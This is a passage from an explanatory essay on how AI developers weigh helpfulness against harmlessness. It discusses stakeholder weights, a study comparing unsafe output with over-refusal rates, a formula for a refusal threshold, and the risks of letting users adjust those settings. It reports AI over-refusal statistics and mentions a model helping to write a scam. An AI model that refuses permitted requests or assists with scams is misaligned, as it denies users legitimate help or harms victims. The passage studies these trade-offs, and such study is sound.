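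Suppose the prompts are questions about medicines. Patients' choices give a = 2 and b = 1, or w = 0.67, while pharmacists' choices give a = 1 and b = 3, or w = 0.25. More data would make both weights more precise but wouldn't show which group should decide. Fitting all the choices together gives a weight in between, but the developer can raise it by recruiting more patients. Some of the people affected may not be in the data at all, such as the victim of a scam that a model helped to write.

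Mu and colleagues' results involve a similar choice. Their summary measure, the F1 score, treats avoiding unsafe content and avoiding over-refusal symmetrically. The policy trained with rules scores 97.1%, and the one trained with human safety labels scores 91.7%. But the policy trained with human labels produced 2.73 percentage points less unsafe content and 12.31 points more over-refusal, so it is better for anyone who thinks a point of unsafe content is more than 4.5 times as bad as a point of over-refusal.

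Two people may want different weights only because they disagree about facts, such as how often users make dangerous requests or how much a model's answer adds to what a search engine would provide. Evidence can answer those questions. If the two still disagree about how many users it is acceptable to frustrate to prevent one harmful answer, further tests of the model won't help.

### Who should decide the trade-off?

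Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond. Their method turns that agreement into a reward. Rame and colleagues object that fixing the weights before training leaves the trade-off to engineers. They argue that choosing the weights afterwards is more transparent, because people can see what each option does.

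A number such as w = 0.6 is hard for people outside the training team to discuss. It may help to show them pairs of real responses that score the same at the proposed weight. In the locked-car example, the instructions for opening the door and the advice to call roadside assistance score the same at w = 0.6. People can say whether they think the two responses are equally good without knowing anything about rewards.

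*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* offers a way to separate the factual part from the value judgement. Suppose a system estimates the probability that a request is malicious. The best rule is to refuse when that probability is at least:

cost of a wrong refusal / (cost of a wrong refusal + cost of wrongly helping)

If wrongly helping is 20 times as bad as wrongly refusing, the model should refuse requests with more than a 4.8% chance of being malicious. If it is five times as bad, the threshold is 16.7%. The model would therefore refuse a request with a 10% chance of being malicious under the first ratio and answer it under the second. Developers can test the 10% estimate against data and leave the ratio to whoever has the authority to set it.

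The paper recommends this separation when goals are uncertain, disputed or likely to change. It makes an exception when users would find the decision rule too hard to apply well, because building the preferences into the system can then be better. Many chat assistant users would probably struggle to pick a sensible weight for harmlessness.

Letting users choose the weight also has risks for other people. The paper on LambdaMix points out that users could turn down the weight on harmlessness, and advises developers to test the available settings and restrict them where necessary. Rame and colleagues worry that personalised models could reinforce users' biases, and they support "personalization within bounds". Somebody still has to set those bounds, as a company does when it lets users pick only values of w between 0.3 and 0.7.
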